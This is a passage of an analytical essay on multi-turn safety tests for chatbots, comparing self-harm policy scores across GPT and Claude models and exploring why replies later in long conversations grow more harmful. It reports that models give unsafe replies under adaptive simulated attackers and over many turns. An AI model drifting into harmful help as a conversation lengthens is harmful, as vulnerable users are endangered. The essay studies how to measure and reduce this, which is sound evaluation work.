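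By May 2026 OpenAI had added tests with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the users as realistic but adversarial. The score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with policy, whereas the standard tests grade only the final reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both kinds of score for self-harm:

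| Model | Every reply, simulated user | Final reply only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.856 | 0.945 |

The share of replies that broke the policy rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety declined much less on the final-reply test, where it improved between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Newer models weren't worse on every subject, since the mental health score with simulated users improved from 0.820 for GPT-5.5 to 0.991 for Sol.

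We can't infer from the share of harmful replies how many conversations went wrong. If each of Sol's replies had an independent 14.4% chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies would have a 21% chance of containing no harmful ones. But the same overall rate could come from a minority of conversations in which every reply was harmful. OpenAI's description of these tests omits the number of turns and the scores at each turn, so we can't tell whether late replies were worse than early ones.

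OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than Sol on all three subjects in these simulations and resisted adaptive attackers better over multiple turns. In the tests with adaptive attackers, a model that faces n attacks succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is a suitable standard because users can retry.

OpenAI also tried to predict how Sol would behave after release. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol write a new final reply to each. The results suggested that the share of replies breaking the mental health policy would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. GPT-5.5 had written all the earlier replies, so this method can't show how the conversations would have gone if Sol had written them.

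Anthropic also tests conversations of several turns. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely fixed this. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 over several turns, although its replies were sometimes too long and too detailed. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

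*Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a larger change. In multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, 94% of that model's responses were appropriate, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary links the improvement to updated graders that check for crisis referrals, among other things, so some of the 30-point difference may come from the change in grading criteria.

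### Why a late reply might fail

One possible cause is that the reward didn't cover what happens later in a conversation. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described reinforcement learning as giving the model a prompt, asking it for responses and rating them. Such training can't penalize an earlier reply for where the conversation led, and if most prompts are opening messages, replies late in a conversation get hardly any training.

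Training may also include too few long conversations about dangerous subjects. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If training prompts followed the same mix, about one in eight batches of 256 prompts would contain such a message, and few of those messages would come late in a conversation. Developers can include more of these conversations, and OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 Instant to recognize subtle warning signs across long conversations.

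Such training seems to help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that changes to policies and training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Because the training taught models to use what users had said earlier, the result also fits the explanation that they had been overlooking that context.

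A model may also lose track of its early instructions, though Anthropic's tests suggest that this loss is at most partial. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The instructions might have less effect in a conversation that lasts for hundreds of turns.

A developer could separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content by making the same dangerous request at the first turn, after forty turns of unrelated chat, and after forty turns in which the model agreed with the user. If the model refused at the first turn but complied in both longer conversations, length would be the likely cause. If it complied only after the forty turns of agreement, the cause would be the content.

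Finally, replies later in a conversation may look more harmful because of which users stay. Suppose that in half of all conversations the model writes a harmful reply 20% of the time, at every turn, and that in the other half it never does. Users who want harmful material tend to leave when they don't get it, so suppose also that after each turn 50% of users leave the safe conversations and 10% leave the others. The overall harm rate is 10% at the first turn. After five turns, the safe conversations make up only 5% of those remaining, and the overall rate is 19%, although the model hasn't become less safe in any conversation. Transcripts that reach a newspaper or a court are even less representative, because people publish them when something has gone wrong.

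Simulated users can be made to stay, which removes the effect of users leaving. But an adversarial simulated user may make more difficult requests as the conversation goes on. Even then, harm doesn't always rise. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the average toxicity of the replies peaked in the third of eight rounds.

### Why the discount factor stays hidden

Any of these causes could make late replies worse, and so could a low discount factor (γ). A thumbs rating applies to one reply, and if the episode ends with that reply, there are no later rewards to discount. Raising γ would then change nothing unless OpenAI also collected scores for what happened afterwards, so its remark about short-term feedback does not necessarily mean that γ was too low.

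The model that users talk to can also change during a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, describing a system that may switch models when a conversation becomes sensitive. The system chooses a model for each message, so early and late replies in one transcript may come from models trained with different rewards. The October update complicated this further because OpenAI retrained the model and also expanded the switching, added crisis resources and reminded users to take breaks.

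Testing the model without these additions removes part of the problem. OpenAI runs its hard tests without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. But successive models usually differ in their data and training methods, so a newer model's better score doesn't show that γ contributed to the improvement.

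Discounting within a conversation doesn't explain some late failures. A user may reveal a harmful intention in one chat and ask for dangerous details in another. If each training episode is one conversation, harm in the next one gets no weight, even with a discount factor γ of 1. OpenAI gave its models short summaries of warning signs from earlier conversations to help with such cases. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

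A company could isolate the effect of the discount factor by training two versions that differed only in γ, assigning users to them at random and having people label every reply. To distinguish a harm rate of 0.03% from one of 0.02% by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 390,000 labelled replies from each version, and as many again for each stage of the conversation it wanted to compare. It would also have to give some users a version it expected to be less safe in long conversations.
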